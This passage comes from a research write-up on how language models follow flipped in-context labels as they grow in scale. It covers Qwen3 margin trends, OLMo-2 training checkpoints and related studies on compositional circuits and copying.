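In the Qwen3 series, the average flipped-label margin rises above zero at around 1 billion parameters, so models don't need tens of billions of parameters to favor a flipped label. The models that reversed most of their answers in 2023 were far larger, but the comparison isn't direct, because Qwen3 is much newer and the four distinctions are simpler than some of the tasks in the earlier paper.

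The change also looks gradual. The margin rose by small amounts before the larger increase, so a researcher with only the three smaller models could have predicted that the 8-billion-parameter model would favor flipped labels, but would have underestimated by how much. Continuing the trend from 1.7 to 4 billion parameters gives a margin of about 0.5 nats at 8 billion, half the actual figure. The margin rose faster than this trend mostly because growth in $P$ slowed from 0.94 nats in one step to 0.33 in the next, while $R$ kept growing at a similar rate.

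A model can have an average margin above zero without reversing most of its answers. If the margins on individual prompts were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2 nats, the four models would follow the flipped labels on about 49%, 53%, 57% and 70% of prompts. The real percentages could be higher or lower, depending on how much the margins vary.

The series also leaves out part of the pattern that Wei and colleagues described. Their small models often kept to the ordinary labels, which would give a clearly negative margin, but even the smallest Qwen3 model has a margin near zero. Gao and Gao therefore can't show how a model gets from ignoring flipped labels to being evenly balanced. They also have no models above 8 billion parameters. SmolLM3-3B and Llama-3.2-3B had values of $R$ and $P$ similar to those of Qwen3-4B, but only Qwen3 was tested at several sizes.

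Gao and Gao conclude that following flipped labels requires no new component, because readers, brakes and a gate are all present at 0.6 billion parameters. This may not be true of every model family. They also tested two OLMo-2 models throughout training, using 30 prompts at each stage. The 7-billion-parameter model learned to match a new sentence to labels by class, but the 1-billion-parameter model had not learned to do so after 4 trillion tokens.

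Other work also suggests that a mechanism can develop well before accuracy improves. Wessel's *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Compositional Circuit* studies how models apply abstract rules from examples. The relevant heads were already working when accuracy was still low, and their individual effects grew by up to eight times as the number of demonstrations rose from one to ten.

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *From Copying to Composition*, found a similar delay during training. Their prompts define endings for made-up words and ask for a combination that no example shows, so a model that copies the closest example gets it wrong. In OLMo-2-7B, the requested meaning began to influence the answer more than the closest example did after 336 to 630 billion training tokens, but accuracy did not pass chance until about 1.5 trillion.

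Across 17 models, Yang and colleagues found that size did not determine which ones copied. Pythia-12B preferred the copied answer, while Qwen3-1.7B, with about a seventh of the parameters, preferred the one that followed the definitions. Their task doesn't use flipped labels, but like flipped-label tests, it requires a model to use meanings defined in the prompt.
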